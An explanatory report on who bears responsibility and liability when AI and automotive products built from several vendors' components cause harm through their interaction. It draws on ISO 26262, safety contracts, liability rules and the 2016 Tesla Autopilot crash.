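# Allocating responsibility when AI harm emerges from parts supplied by different vendors

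## How parts that each work can cause harm together

Many AI products combine parts from several companies, and some of the harm they cause comes from how the parts interact. It is then hard to tell which company should have prevented the harm and which should pay for it. Carmakers and aircraft makers have faced the same question for decades because they also build products from other firms' parts.

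Suppose an online mattress shop's website has a customer-service agent that runs on a language model from one company, which promises that the model will answer from the text it receives. A search tool from another company finds the passage in the shop's documents that best matches the customer's question. A consultancy wrote the standing instructions, which require the model to answer in two sentences and not refer customers to the small print. A customer asks whether she can return a mattress after opening it. The search tool finds the right passage, which allows opened mattresses to be returned within 60 days, but doesn't retrieve the next one, which excludes sale items. The model repeats the 60-day rule accurately and briefly. She buys a sale mattress for $900, opens it and dislikes it, and the shop refuses to refund her.

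All three products did what their makers promised. The harm came from what each company assumed about the others' work. The search company assumed that somebody would open the document and read on. The model developer, the company that trained the model, assumed that the text it received would be complete. The consultancy assumed that the answers would be complete and that a link to the policy would therefore be unnecessary. Each of these is an assumption of use, a condition that must hold in the finished system for the component to be safe. The interface is the point where two companies' work meets, including everything each assumes about the other. Here the shop is both the integrator, the company that combines the components, and the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished system to use.

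### Strict and loose emergent failure

An emergent failure is harm that components cause by interacting, when no single component's behaviour was enough to cause it. In the strict sense, every component meets its specification, as in the mattress case. In the loose sense, one component departs from its specification, but that alone would not have caused the harm. Suppose the shop had shortened its return period a week earlier, and the search tool had stopped refreshing its copy of the policy, which it should do every night. The search tool would clearly be at fault, but the customer might have caught the error if the consultancy's instructions had let the agent show a link.

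Most real cases are of the loose kind. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for years that safety engineers focus too much on broken parts. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that component failures still cause many losses, that interactions among components "all independently working as designed" are becoming more common and more important, and that several kinds of cause usually combine. One of her examples is the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, where alarms and level sensors did not work. But the operators also had inadequate procedures and a control board that gave them inaccurate information, the relief system could not handle a large release of liquid, and trailers stood too close to a hazardous unit.

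The *STPA Primer*, a guide to the hazard-analysis method based on Leveson's theory, distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, one or more components fail. A component interaction accident can result from design flaws or unsafe interactions even when no component has failed. Traditional remedies such as redundancy and safety margins protect against component failures but do little about software. In Leveson's account, software causes losses when it does exactly what its developers intended but that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. She attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, often wrong or incomplete assumptions about the system that the software controls.

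This makes the strict sense less clear than it looks, because much depends on who wrote the specification. Given the same facts, the search company can say that its tool met the specification, and the shop can reply that any sensible specification would have covered exceptions.

AI components add a further difficulty because their specifications are often statistical. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) imagine a skin-cancer detector whose tests indicate 94 per cent accuracy. If it performs as promised, the developer can say that any wrong diagnosis was one of the expected errors. On that reading, nearly every individual mistake falls within specification, even when an engineer would call a comparable error in a valve or a brake a failure.

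### Why AI supply chains are prone to it

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) give two reasons to expect emergent failures from AI products: effects compound as they pass between components, and each company generally sees only the part it manages. They call the accumulated interactions a cascade. A component may add information (as a search tool does), change how the model behaves, bring in facts about the user, block certain outputs or reformat the answer. Each step's output feeds the next, so an effect can grow, shrink or disappear.

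Their main example is a chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental-health support.

1. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed".
2. A proprietary database adds the employee's recent messages, which concern project deadlines and late-night work.
3. An AI service checks whether this amounts to a mental-health crisis, and returns a positive result.
4. A crisis intervention plan goes to the company server that hosts the chatbot.
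5. The server passes the plan and the context to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to download, and the model generates a therapeutic reply to a crisis.
6. The reply reaches the employee, and a formal report goes on file.

A passing remark about stress has become a high-priority workplace case. Neumann and Singh use this chatbot to illustrate the mechanism; they did not build it or measure anything with it. The database fetched relevant messages, and the model's reply fitted the plan it received. The supplier of the crisis service, the part most likely to be blamed, may have tested it on ordinary messages, but here the database gave it a selection full of deadlines and late nights.

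Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) write in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that statistical guarantees may not hold once systems are combined, and that suppliers may have evaluated their components against different threats. In the mildest case, small error rates compound. If three components are each right 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and a good answer needs all three to be right, the chain is right about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). In the chatbot the errors are probably not independent, because the database's output decides which cases the crisis service sees. No supplier's own accuracy figure would show this dependence. Neumann and Singh also cite earlier evidence that performance degrades along chains of small AI models, though they do not estimate how often deployed products fail in this way.

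Limited visibility also contributes to the harm. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see along its own supply chain its "accountability horizon", which may be only a step or two away. The limit can be very near for system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompts, which can significantly alter the model's behaviour, but can see only what it contributed. The consultancy in the mattress example could not have checked its wording against instructions the model developer had already put in place.

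*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study that Microsoft helped to fund, describes what each party tends to know. Model developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose shape it for the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The organisation that uses the system understands that use best but may never hear of problems found further up the supply chain. Commercial confidentiality prevents some of this knowledge from being shared. Some risks are unknown to all the parties, because a risk that arises from the interaction of two companies' technologies may not appear until the system is in use.

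Testing does not easily reveal how parts cause harm together. Neumann and Singh find that audits mostly examine either the model and its components separately or the finished application as a closed box. Testing the parts separately misses what they do together, while testing the whole application may reveal a failure without showing which combination caused it. Publishing the model's weights helps only partly, because the software around the model can stay hidden. What counts as a component also depends on one's point of view. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)*, which applies Leveson's ideas to AI, warns that treating a large model as a single component hides the many components, inputs and human decisions inside it.

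Physical supply chains also have hidden layers, but a gearbox changes little after the carmaker fits it. An AI supplier usually runs its component on its own servers and keeps control of it after the sale. The set of suppliers can also change from one request to the next, especially when AI agents choose their tools as they work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity that lets firms isolate and correct a failure. The network of organisations involved in AI is also large. Starting from 36 model developers, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found about 9,700 linked organisations in some 13,000 public documents. The links include investments and partnerships as well as component sales, so the figure reflects the size of the industry's network, not the length of any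 one product's supply chain.

### The problem of many hands

Political philosophers described the moral side of this problem before it arose in AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it becomes difficult to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and, according to Cooper and colleagues, found the problem at four levels. First, nobody within a company is responsible for every development decision. Second, separate groups of engineers write different modules and borrow others from outside. Third, the finished software depends on other software. Fourth, when hardware is involved, it can be difficult to tell whether the code, the machine or the interface between them caused the harm.

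Thompson returned to the subject decades later in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where he argues against the excuse, common in large organisations, that "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If one person can use this excuse, so can each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He also concedes that even after everyone has received their fair share of blame, the harm can exceed the sum of what they individually did wrong. He proposes giving someone independent and knowledgeable the job, in advance, of monitoring how the organisation is structured and getting its defects corrected, so that there is a person to blame if this does not happen.

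When all the parts of an AI system come from one organisation, its board can appoint someone to oversee them. A mattress shop that uses another company's model cannot appoint anyone to oversee the model's developer, so the duty of oversight between companies has to come from another source.

### Four instruments that assign responsibility

Engineering standards can require a supplier to record its assumptions of use and can specify who must check them. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, does this even for a part whose maker does not yet know which vehicle it will go into (a "safety element out of context"). Standards apply early, while a design is still easy to change. However, they bind only companies that adopt them or must follow them under a contract or law, and they do not compensate victims. Cooper and colleagues make the related point that standards of care in AI provide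 a baseline for judging conduct but do not guarantee accountability on their own.

Contracts can be far more exact. Two companies can agree on who tests the interface, who reports a change, and who covers whose losses (an indemnity). But a contract binds only the parties to it. The shop has an agreement with the search company but probably none with that company's own supplier. Two companies also cannot sign away the rights of an injured third party. Cobbe and colleagues note that AI providers use standard-form contracts, at least with smaller customers, so the firm that integrates the parts may have little chance to negotiate the terms.

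Regulation binds the kinds of company that a statute names, whether or not they agree. A regulator can demand tests and documents before anyone comes to harm, and can fine a company or stop it selling. Fines normally go to the state, not the victim. Reed and colleagues also point out that regulators assume the company they regulate knows the risks of its activity and can control them, an assumption that does not fit supply chains. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, therefore calls for rules that move information down the chain to the firms that need it, and for ways to send problems back up to the supplier best placed to fix them.

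Civil liability lets an injured person recover money from those legally responsible, who can include a supplier with whom the victim never had a contract. It mostly applies after harm has occurred, though the prospect of paying may change what companies do beforehand. Under fault liability, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for kinds of harm that the law specifies, such as injury from a defective product, however careful it was.

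Fault liability works quite well for the stalled search tool but badly for the original mattress case, where the customer would have to show that one of the companies should have foreseen a combination that none of them could see in full. A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, mentions that the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability for algorithmic systems. Strict liability would remove the dispute over whether a company took enough care. But if the rule requires a defective product, someone must still decide whether the defect lay in the search tool, the model or the agent as a whole.

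### When one of the responsible companies cannot pay

When a court finds several companies liable, how much the victim can collect from each depends on the type of liability. Under several liability, each company owes the victim only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make any one of them pay the whole loss, and that company then has recourse, a right to recover money from the others.

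Suppose the loss is $10 million, and a court assigns 50 per cent to the integrator, 30 per cent to the model developer and 20 per cent to the search company. If all three can pay, they end up paying $5 million, $3 million and $2 million under either rule. Now suppose the integrator is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

| Rule, with the integrator bankrupt | Victim bears | Model developer pays | Search company pays |
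|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $5m | $3m | $2m |
| Joint and several; victim collects everything from the search company, which recovers $3m from the developer | $0 | $3m | $7m |
| Joint and several; the two solvent companies split the missing $5m in the ratio 30 to 20 | $0 | $6m | $4m |

The rules differ mainly in who bears the risk that a responsible company goes bankrupt. Under several liability the victim bears it, while joint and several liability shifts it to whichever responsible companies still have money, which can be harsh on a minor contributor. The law firm Kennedys, in *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, warns clients that a defendant in the United States with a seemingly small share may owe the full judgment. The rule varies within the country, and the American Law Institute's *Torts* (2000), an influential restatement of American law on apportioning liability,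 sets out separate tracks for joint and several liability, several liability, a version that reallocates missing shares, and hybrids that depend on a threshold percentage. Ontario's Negligence Act, reproduced in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability*, makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable to the victim and divides the damages among them by degree of fault, unless they have agreed otherwise by contract. An indemnity can therefore change how the companies split the damages without affecting the victim's claim.

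One reason to favour joint and several liability for emergent failures in particular is that the harm may be impossible to divide among the vendors. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) distinguishes harm that can be divided from harm that cannot. Where each wrongdoer caused a separate injury, several liability already makes each one bear the cost of what it did. The customer's $900 loss cannot be divided between the search tool and the instructions, because she would have lost nothing if either had been absent.

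If every component was necessary for the harm, causation alone gives no reason to split responsibility 50, 30 and 20 percent rather than any other way. The percentages have to come from a judgement about something else, such as who was careless or who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and the formulas for dividing a loss differ in which of these factors they include.

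## How ISO 26262 treats parts built before the vehicle is known

Carmakers buy much of a car's electronics as complete units, such as cameras or steering controllers, from tier 1 suppliers. Tier 2 suppliers sell parts and software to tier 1 suppliers, and the chipmaker is usually at tier 2 or further back. Designing a new chip for every car would cost too much, so a chipmaker sells the same chip to many customers and may start work before it knows which vehicles will use the chip. Kurt Schuler of Arteris, which licenses chip designs, says in Embedded Computing Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains* that his company does not know "what the end safety goals of a system are going to be".

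ISO 26262 is the main standard for dividing safety work along this chain. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018.

### Which hazards the standard covers

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction, including hazards from the interaction of several systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018), which contains the rules on suppliers, excludes dangers such as fire and electric shock unless a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when it has no fault. The standard therefore covers an airbag that inflates on an empty road, but not how well a working airbag protects someone in a crash.

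The analysis starts from a function of the whole vehicle, called an "item" in the standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), the guide to the first edition, uses the airbag as an example. One hazard is that the airbag inflates without a crash, so the safety goal is to prevent that. Engineers might meet the goal with two independent accelerometers and two firing circuits, so that the airbag inflates only if both circuits close.

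Each safety goal gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers set it by rating the hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E1 (the driving situation is very rare) to E4 (it is common), and controllability from C1 (almost any driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (the driver could hardly avoid it). The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three numbers produces the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If a fault can pull a car out of its lane at motorway speed and the driver can hardly correct it, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 and the goal is ASIL D. If most drivers could correct it, controllability falls to C2 and the goal becomes ASIL C.

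These ratings depend on judgement. Ekkehard Helmig, a German lawyer writing for the conference organiser IQPC, calls the assumptions behind them "inevitably subjective and arbitrary". One assumption is that the driver is not tired, has average experience and obeys the traffic rules.

Parts inherit the level of the goal they serve, and that level determines how rigorous the work must be. Under the first edition's guidance, a system with an ASIL C or D goal needs a functional safety assessment, which evaluates whether the system is safe enough. At ASIL B the companies may do a lighter assessment or none, and at ASIL A the standard makes no recommendation. A tier 2 supplier whose parts serve only an ASIL A goal may therefore undergo no assessment of its own, even when other goals for the same system are at ASIL D.

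### What the carmaker and its suppliers must agree

Under ISO 26262, customer and supplier comply with the standard jointly and write down who does what in a development interface agreement (DIA). This applies at every level, so the carmaker has one agreement with its tier 1 supplier, and the tier 1 has another with its tier 2. The standard does not prescribe how the companies divide the work. According to slides from Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian forum on automotive software, even the hazard analysis could go to a supplier, because safety emerges from the whole system.

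Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), an episode of a podcast for safety engineers, lists the eleven things a DIA must contain. Each side names a safety manager. The two companies decide together which of the standard's activities to skip or alter, because one company's shortcut may leave the other with a document it cannot use. They list the activities each will perform and state who does the work, who answers for it, and who must be consulted. They also list the documents and other information they will exchange, and the processes and tools they will use to work together.

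The DIA must also record numerical hardware targets for faults that could cause danger on their own and for hidden faults that become dangerous when a second fault occurs. It must specify who performs safety validation, usually the carmaker, to check that the safety measures are effective enough to meet every safety goal. The remaining three items concern the assessment of the supplier's work, including the customer's right to send an auditor to the supplier's premises.

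Each company is responsible for analysing what it can see. A supplier assesses its own component, including whether the component's safety measures could create new hazards. According to ISO's first-edition guide, this assessment is limited in scope because safety can be judged only for the whole item. The carmaker makes that judgement, relying partly on the suppliers' reports. It puts the evidence into a safety case, a documented argument that the item is free from unreasonable risk in its intended use. According to the guide, companies often neglect the argument and present many pages of evidence without explaining how it supports the safety goals.

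In practice, many DIAs are just a table of documents with a column showing who writes each one. Applied FuSa objects that the standard requires companies to assign activities, and a single document may depend on activities at several companies. A test report can have one named author even though nobody has agreed who will measure the delay between two suppliers' units. The podcast bases this on experience rather than a survey, but others describe similar habits. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a set of slides from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, mentions "tick box" attitudes. *The Development Interface Agreement playbook*, from the consultancy LHP, lists four common reasons why DIAs fail at audit: checks that nobody is responsible for, undocumented handovers of tools and data, no item-level definition of scope, and a missing or broken update procedure.

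The update procedure matters most when a supplier finds a problem late. The standard treats the correction as a change, so someone submits a change request, and the companies analyse and evaluate it before making and documenting the change. The 2018 edition added material on managing safety anomalies. If the change affects the safety of the whole item, the carmaker may have to update its assessment. But the process starts only if the supplier tells its customer, which may then have to tell its own customer. A DIA should therefore specify who reports what to whom and how quickly. Otherwise, a tier 2 supplier can correct its own records while the carmaker still relies on the old ones.

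### How a supplier builds for a vehicle it has to imagine

A DIA works well when customer and supplier plan a project together. For a part that already exists when the project begins, such as a chip, a piece of software or a whole subsystem, ISO 26262 offers a different method, the safety element out of context (SEooC). ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, and Rogerson's *Components taken out of context* describe the steps from the integrator's and the chipmakers' sides.

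1. The supplier assumes a context. Linear Technology, which made battery-management chips, asked carmakers about their plans and then made assumptions about such things as cell voltage and the danger of overcharging.
2. From this context the supplier derives safety requirements, each with an ASIL, and develops the part to meet them.
3. The supplier writes a safety manual containing the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use.
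4. The integrator compares the assumed requirements with those of the real vehicle, and checks that every assumption of use holds. It must follow the manual's instructions or justify any departure from them.
5. If something does not match, the integrator rejects the part or adds safety measures. The supplier may add a feature, or the customer may put an extra component around the chip.

董 (2026) reports in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* how the Chinese chipmaker Novosense divides the burden of proof. The chipmaker shows that it developed the chip on the stated assumptions and that the chip meets its ASIL within them. The tier 1 supplier shows that it integrated the chip correctly and that the assumptions hold in the real vehicle. The carmaker shows that the vehicle meets its safety goals. This division suits a chipmaker because it leaves the checking to its customers, but the German guideline also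 gives that duty to the integrator.

Novosense describes two common disputes. In the first, a customer puts a chip rated for ASIL C into an ASIL D system. The chipmaker says that the customer exceeded the permitted use, and the customer says that the limits were unclear. This can be acceptable if the customer adds other safety mechanisms and supplies the evidence for them. In the second, the chipmaker assumes in its safety manual that the customer will use an external watchdog, a separate circuit that monitors the chip, but the customer relies on an internal one. The customer may still quote the chipmaker's figures for how many faults the safety mechanisms catch, even though those figures no longer apply.

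Road tests are unlikely to expose this kind of mistake. Xi Wenxia, a chip-safety specialist whom 董 also quotes, explains that they cannot reproduce the full range of faults inside a chip. Xi recommends that integrators check the assumptions one by one and, where necessary, inject faults to see whether the protection works. They may also have to repeat the check, since Novosense says that a new version of the chip or a move to another production line requires reassessing the effect on the controller and the vehicle.

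ISO 26262 exempts an off-the-shelf part developed as an SEooC from the clause that requires a DIA, although the part's assumptions must still be validated in the target vehicle. The safety manual, which the supplier writes alone, may then be the only safety document that passes between supplier and customer. Schuler and Novosense both favour agreeing on the assumptions in a DIA anyway, so that the customer has to respond to them.

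The developer of a general-purpose AI model is in much the same position as the chipmaker. Under a similar scheme, the model developer in the mattress case would have written down its assumption that the text would be complete, and the shop would have had to check that assumption against the search tool.

### A 200-millisecond limit and a delay of 220

Suppose a car uses a camera to help it keep to its lane. If the picture freezes, the car will steer by an old image, so the carmaker requires the steering assistance to stop within 200 milliseconds (ms) of the fault. The camera supplier developed its product out of context and assumed that the camera would take 60 ms to detect the frozen picture, the warning 20 ms to reach the steering controller, and the controller 100 ms to react. These times add up to 180 ms, leaving a margin of 20 ms.

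In the real car, the warning passes through a gateway, a computer that carries messages between the vehicle's networks. This adds 40 ms.

60 + 20 + 40 + 100 = 220 ms

The camera detects the fault in 60 ms, as specified. The gateway takes 40 ms, within the 50 ms its specification allows. The steering controller reacts within 100 ms of receiving the warning. Every part meets its specification, but the assistance stops 20 ms too late, which is an emergent failure in the strict sense. In those 20 ms, a car travelling at 108 km/h goes another 60 centimetres.

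| Company | Its duty | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Camera supplier | Detect the fault within 60 ms; tell customers that the design assumes 20 ms for the warning to arrive | A test report with a longer detection time, or a safety manual that omits the 20 ms |
| Gateway supplier | Pass on messages within the 50 ms that the carmaker specified | A timing report with a delay above 50 ms |
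| Steering supplier | React within 100 ms of receiving the warning | A test report with a longer reaction time |
| Carmaker, as integrator | Check the 20 ms assumption against the real network; test the whole sequence | An assumptions checklist with no entry for the 20 ms, or one that ignores the gateway; no test from fault to reaction |

On these facts the carmaker is in breach, because it set the 200 ms limit, chose the gateway and could obtain all four delays. The answer would change if the safety manual had called only for a "fast connection", since the carmaker would have had no figure to check. It would also change if the DIA had given the integration work to a tier 1 supplier. If the DIA was only a table of documents, it might show who wrote the integration report but not who had to measure the delay.

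The carmaker may have checked the assumption correctly when the camera and the steering controller shared a network, then added the gateway a year later. The gateway supplier would consider 40 ms an ordinary delay and has no reason to know about the camera's margin, so the carmaker's change process has to include sending the new network design back to whoever checked the assumptions.

The companies could recover the 20 ms in several ways. The camera supplier could cut detection time to 40 ms, but the camera would then have fewer images to compare and might raise more false alarms. The steering supplier could cut reaction time to 80 ms. The carmaker could halve the gateway's delay by giving warnings priority, or connect the camera directly. It could also limit how sharply the assistance can steer and show that the car then tolerates 220 ms, but it would have to redo the analysis that produced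 the original time limit. ISO 26262 requires the companies to resolve the mismatch but does not specify which should pay for the change.

### Do written assumptions blur responsibility?

The year after the standard appeared, Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues (2012) argued in *Safety Element out of Context* that distributing requirements between companies through assumptions is inherently ambiguous, which makes it difficult to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. They proposed extensions to the method and tried them on driver software for an electric motor.

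The criticism has force because the supplier and the customer can read the same assumption differently. The supplier means it as a limit on what it promises, but the customer may read it as background, particularly in a long manual full of conditions that its vehicle meets easily. The ZVEI guideline itself warns that users can easily miss the work that an SEooC requires of them. The ambiguity depends on the wording, though, and a manual that specifies 20 ms between two named points leaves little doubt about who had to do what.

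One response is to write the assumptions precisely enough for engineers to compare them systematically. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues propose doing this with "safety contracts", which are technical specifications and not legal agreements, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Each contract states assumptions about a component's surroundings and guarantees how the component will behave if they are met. A strong contract must hold wherever the component is used. A weak contract adds further assumptions, and its guarantees apply only where those also hold.

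The camera's contracts might look like this:

- **Strong:** if the supply voltage stays within its stated range, the camera detects a frozen picture within 60 ms.
- **Weak:** if, in addition, the warning arrives within 20 ms and the controller reacts within 100 ms, the assistance stops within 180 ms.

The network's contract would guarantee delivery within 60 ms (20 for the connection and 40 for the gateway), but the camera's weak contract requires delivery within 20 ms. Comparing the two contracts reveals the conflict before anyone builds a car. It also shows that the camera still works as guaranteed and that only the 180 ms figure is no longer supported. Šljivo and colleagues propose redesigning the system around the component, or modifying or replacing the component.

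Safety contracts are less useful when the supplier has overlooked an assumption. If the camera supplier had guaranteed 180 ms without mentioning the connection, comparing the contracts would have revealed no conflict. Šljivo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of two components with related timing contracts, only one of which mentions the settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Their method also requires both the supplier and the integrator to write contracts, parts of which remain informal. They demonstrated it on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines. This shows that engineers can apply the method to a real product, but not that it prevents disputes between companies. Still, it answers much of Schneider and colleagues' objection, because companies have less to argue about when two written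 figures conflict than when they interpret a manual differently.

### What a court can do with the standard

ISO 26262 assigns responsibility for doing work and producing evidence, but not legal liability. ZVEI's guideline notes that the standard is not an EU or United Nations regulation and that a carmaker can get a vehicle approved without complying with it. The standard can still gain legal force if a contract requires it, a regulation incorporates it, or a court treats it as what a careful company would have done.

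Contracts are the most direct way to bind suppliers to the standard. According to ZVEI, most contracts with suppliers of car electronics explicitly require compliance, so a supplier that ignores the standard is in breach. Helmig treats the DIA as contractual too, since it determines what each supplier owes. Helmig also argues, as a personal opinion, that the duty to keep safety managers independent protects companies throughout the supply chain, including those with no direct agreement.

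When an injured person brings a claim, a court may use the standard as a benchmark. According to Helmig, Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires a manufacturer to take every safety measure that is objectively necessary and reasonable under the state of science and technology when the product goes on sale. Following industry custom is not enough. ZVEI concludes that companies should regard full compliance as the minimum, even though only a judge can decide whether it was necessary in a particular case. Neither source treats compliance as a complete defence, and Helmig adds that a compliant company must still warn drivers about the remaining risks.

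If someone were injured in the lane-keeping example, the documents in the table would probably become evidence. A checklist with no entry for the 20 ms would count against the carmaker. A clear safety manual would help the camera supplier, but a court could still ask whether a supplier that knew how modern cars are built should have allowed for a gateway.

In China, three new mandatory standards, on automatic emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, require a review of functional-safety documents, 董 reports. They do this by referring to the national series of functional-safety standards, which corresponds to ISO 26262. None has a clause specifically about chips, but the requirements pass down from the vehicle to the chips that serve its safety goals. If any company in the chain lacks its evidence, the vehicle's review can stall, and the carmaker can lose time and sales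 before any accident happens.

### Where learned components do not fit

The lane-keeping example fits ISO 26262 because it begins with a fault, the frozen picture. Now suppose the camera, the network and the steering controller have no faults, but the camera's neural network does not recognise a lane marking half covered by snow because it is too unlike the examples it learned from. This is a failure of nominal performance, which the standard excludes. The same problem arose with the Mobileye camera in the Tesla that crashed in 2016.

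The methods for analysing ordinary software do not transfer easily to learned components either. ZVEI's guideline assumes that software failure is not a matter of probability, and that a given fault either violates a safety requirement or does not. Engineers look for possible failures with prompts such as "too late", "too high" and "not at all", and add a safeguard for each dangerous one. A learned component may be right on 99 images and wrong on another that looks much the same to a person. Engineers can estimate its error rate, but they cannot use the prompts to predict which image it will get wrong.

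This also makes assumptions of use harder to write. An integrator can measure whether a message arrives within 20 ms, but it is harder to verify that every road the car will use resembles the roads in the training data, because neither company can fully describe which similarities matter. The supplier can list the conditions it knows about, such as heavy rain or a low sun. If an accident happens in a condition that nobody listed, the supplier can say it never promised to cover that condition, and the integrator can say it was never warned.

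ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards of this kind. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and applies "even in the absence of system failures", according to Leadvent Group's *Understanding ISO 26262*. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a sensor or an algorithm, and then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They also test for dangerous situations they have not yet identified. For the snow-covered marking, the camera supplier might report poor results on partly hidden lines, and the carmaker might switch the function off when the camera detects snow. This makes a vague limit specific enough for the companies to divide responsibility for it, but only after someone has found it.

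ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard needs. It extends the safety work to how companies select, prepare and check training data, and to the evidence that a learned component is safe enough for its purpose. A supplier would then have to explain where its data came from and what the data leaves out, as well as how the finished component performed in tests. Following either document cannot guarantee a complete list of weaknesses, so who bears the loss from an unlisted one remains unsettled.

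The next edition of ISO 26262 is now in draft. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot, running into January 2027, on *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which contains the supplier rules, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), the guidelines. HORIBA MIRA's slides give late 2027 as the publication date. In July, the consultancy Omnex (2026) forecast publication in the second quarter of 2028, but Omnex also expected the ballot to begin a year later than it did, so late 2027 looks more likely.

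Kugler Maag's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* says the planned changes include guidance on training data and on applying the software requirements to machine learning, and predicts that the edition will align with ISO/PAS 8800. The committee has a more basic problem with the "item". HORIBA MIRA points out that the standard's founders had separate systems such as braking and steering in mind, whereas newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. When one computer serves several functions, it is harder to draw the boundaries around each item and between two suppliers' work.

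The draft of the new edition still excludes nominal performance from its scope, so some failures of learned components will remain outside ISO 26262. For example, ISO 21448 will still cover a camera that misses a lane marking while working exactly as built.

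## The Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway and a Tesla Model S drove under its trailer at 74 mph. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked, and the driver died. Investigators found no mechanical problem in the car. The system's makers had not designed it to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path.

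The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both the 2016 Tesla crash and the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The board looks for causes and recommends changes, but it does not assign legal fault. Federal law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

### What Mobileye supplied and what Tesla added

The Israeli company Mobileye supplied Autopilot's camera system. After the crash, its communications chief, Dan Galves, said in a statement published by Electrek that automatic emergency braking at the time was designed to avoid rear-end collisions and would not respond to a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye expected to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path starting in 2018.

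Other companies' systems had the same limit. The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none had designed the emergency braking in their models up to 2016 to respond to crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. NHTSA closed its investigation, which covered 43,781 Teslas, without finding a defect.

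Tesla's Autopilot did much more than brake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), it combined cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead with automatic steering within the lane, though the driver still had to watch the road. The cruise control could also brake for an object that the camera saw but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar also detected it.

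Tesla pointed to this feature in its reply to Mobileye, which TechYes reproduced. It said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for anything in the car's path that the camera and radar both confirmed, but that the trailer's high, white side and radar signature had prevented braking in this case. Mobileye and Tesla were therefore describing the same car's braking differently. Once an integrator adds its own logic to a component, the supplier's list of limits no longer fully describes the finished product. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck".

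Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use the automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps and no crossing traffic. The software enforced neither instruction strictly. The road at Williston had junctions and private driveways, yet Autopilot would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Above 45 mph, drivers could keep their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes, depending on conditions, before the first warning. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

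### The dispute between the two companies

Mobileye announced in July 2016 that it was parting with Tesla. In September its chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that the reason was safety and that Tesla was "pushing the envelope" (*Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together*, Fortune, 2016). Shashua also objected that Tesla boasted about Autopilot's abilities while warning drivers to hold the wheel.

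Tesla gave a commercial explanation the next day, according to Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). Tesla said Mobileye had learned that Tesla was developing its own vision system, tried to make it stop and pay more, and withdrew support for future hardware when Tesla refused.

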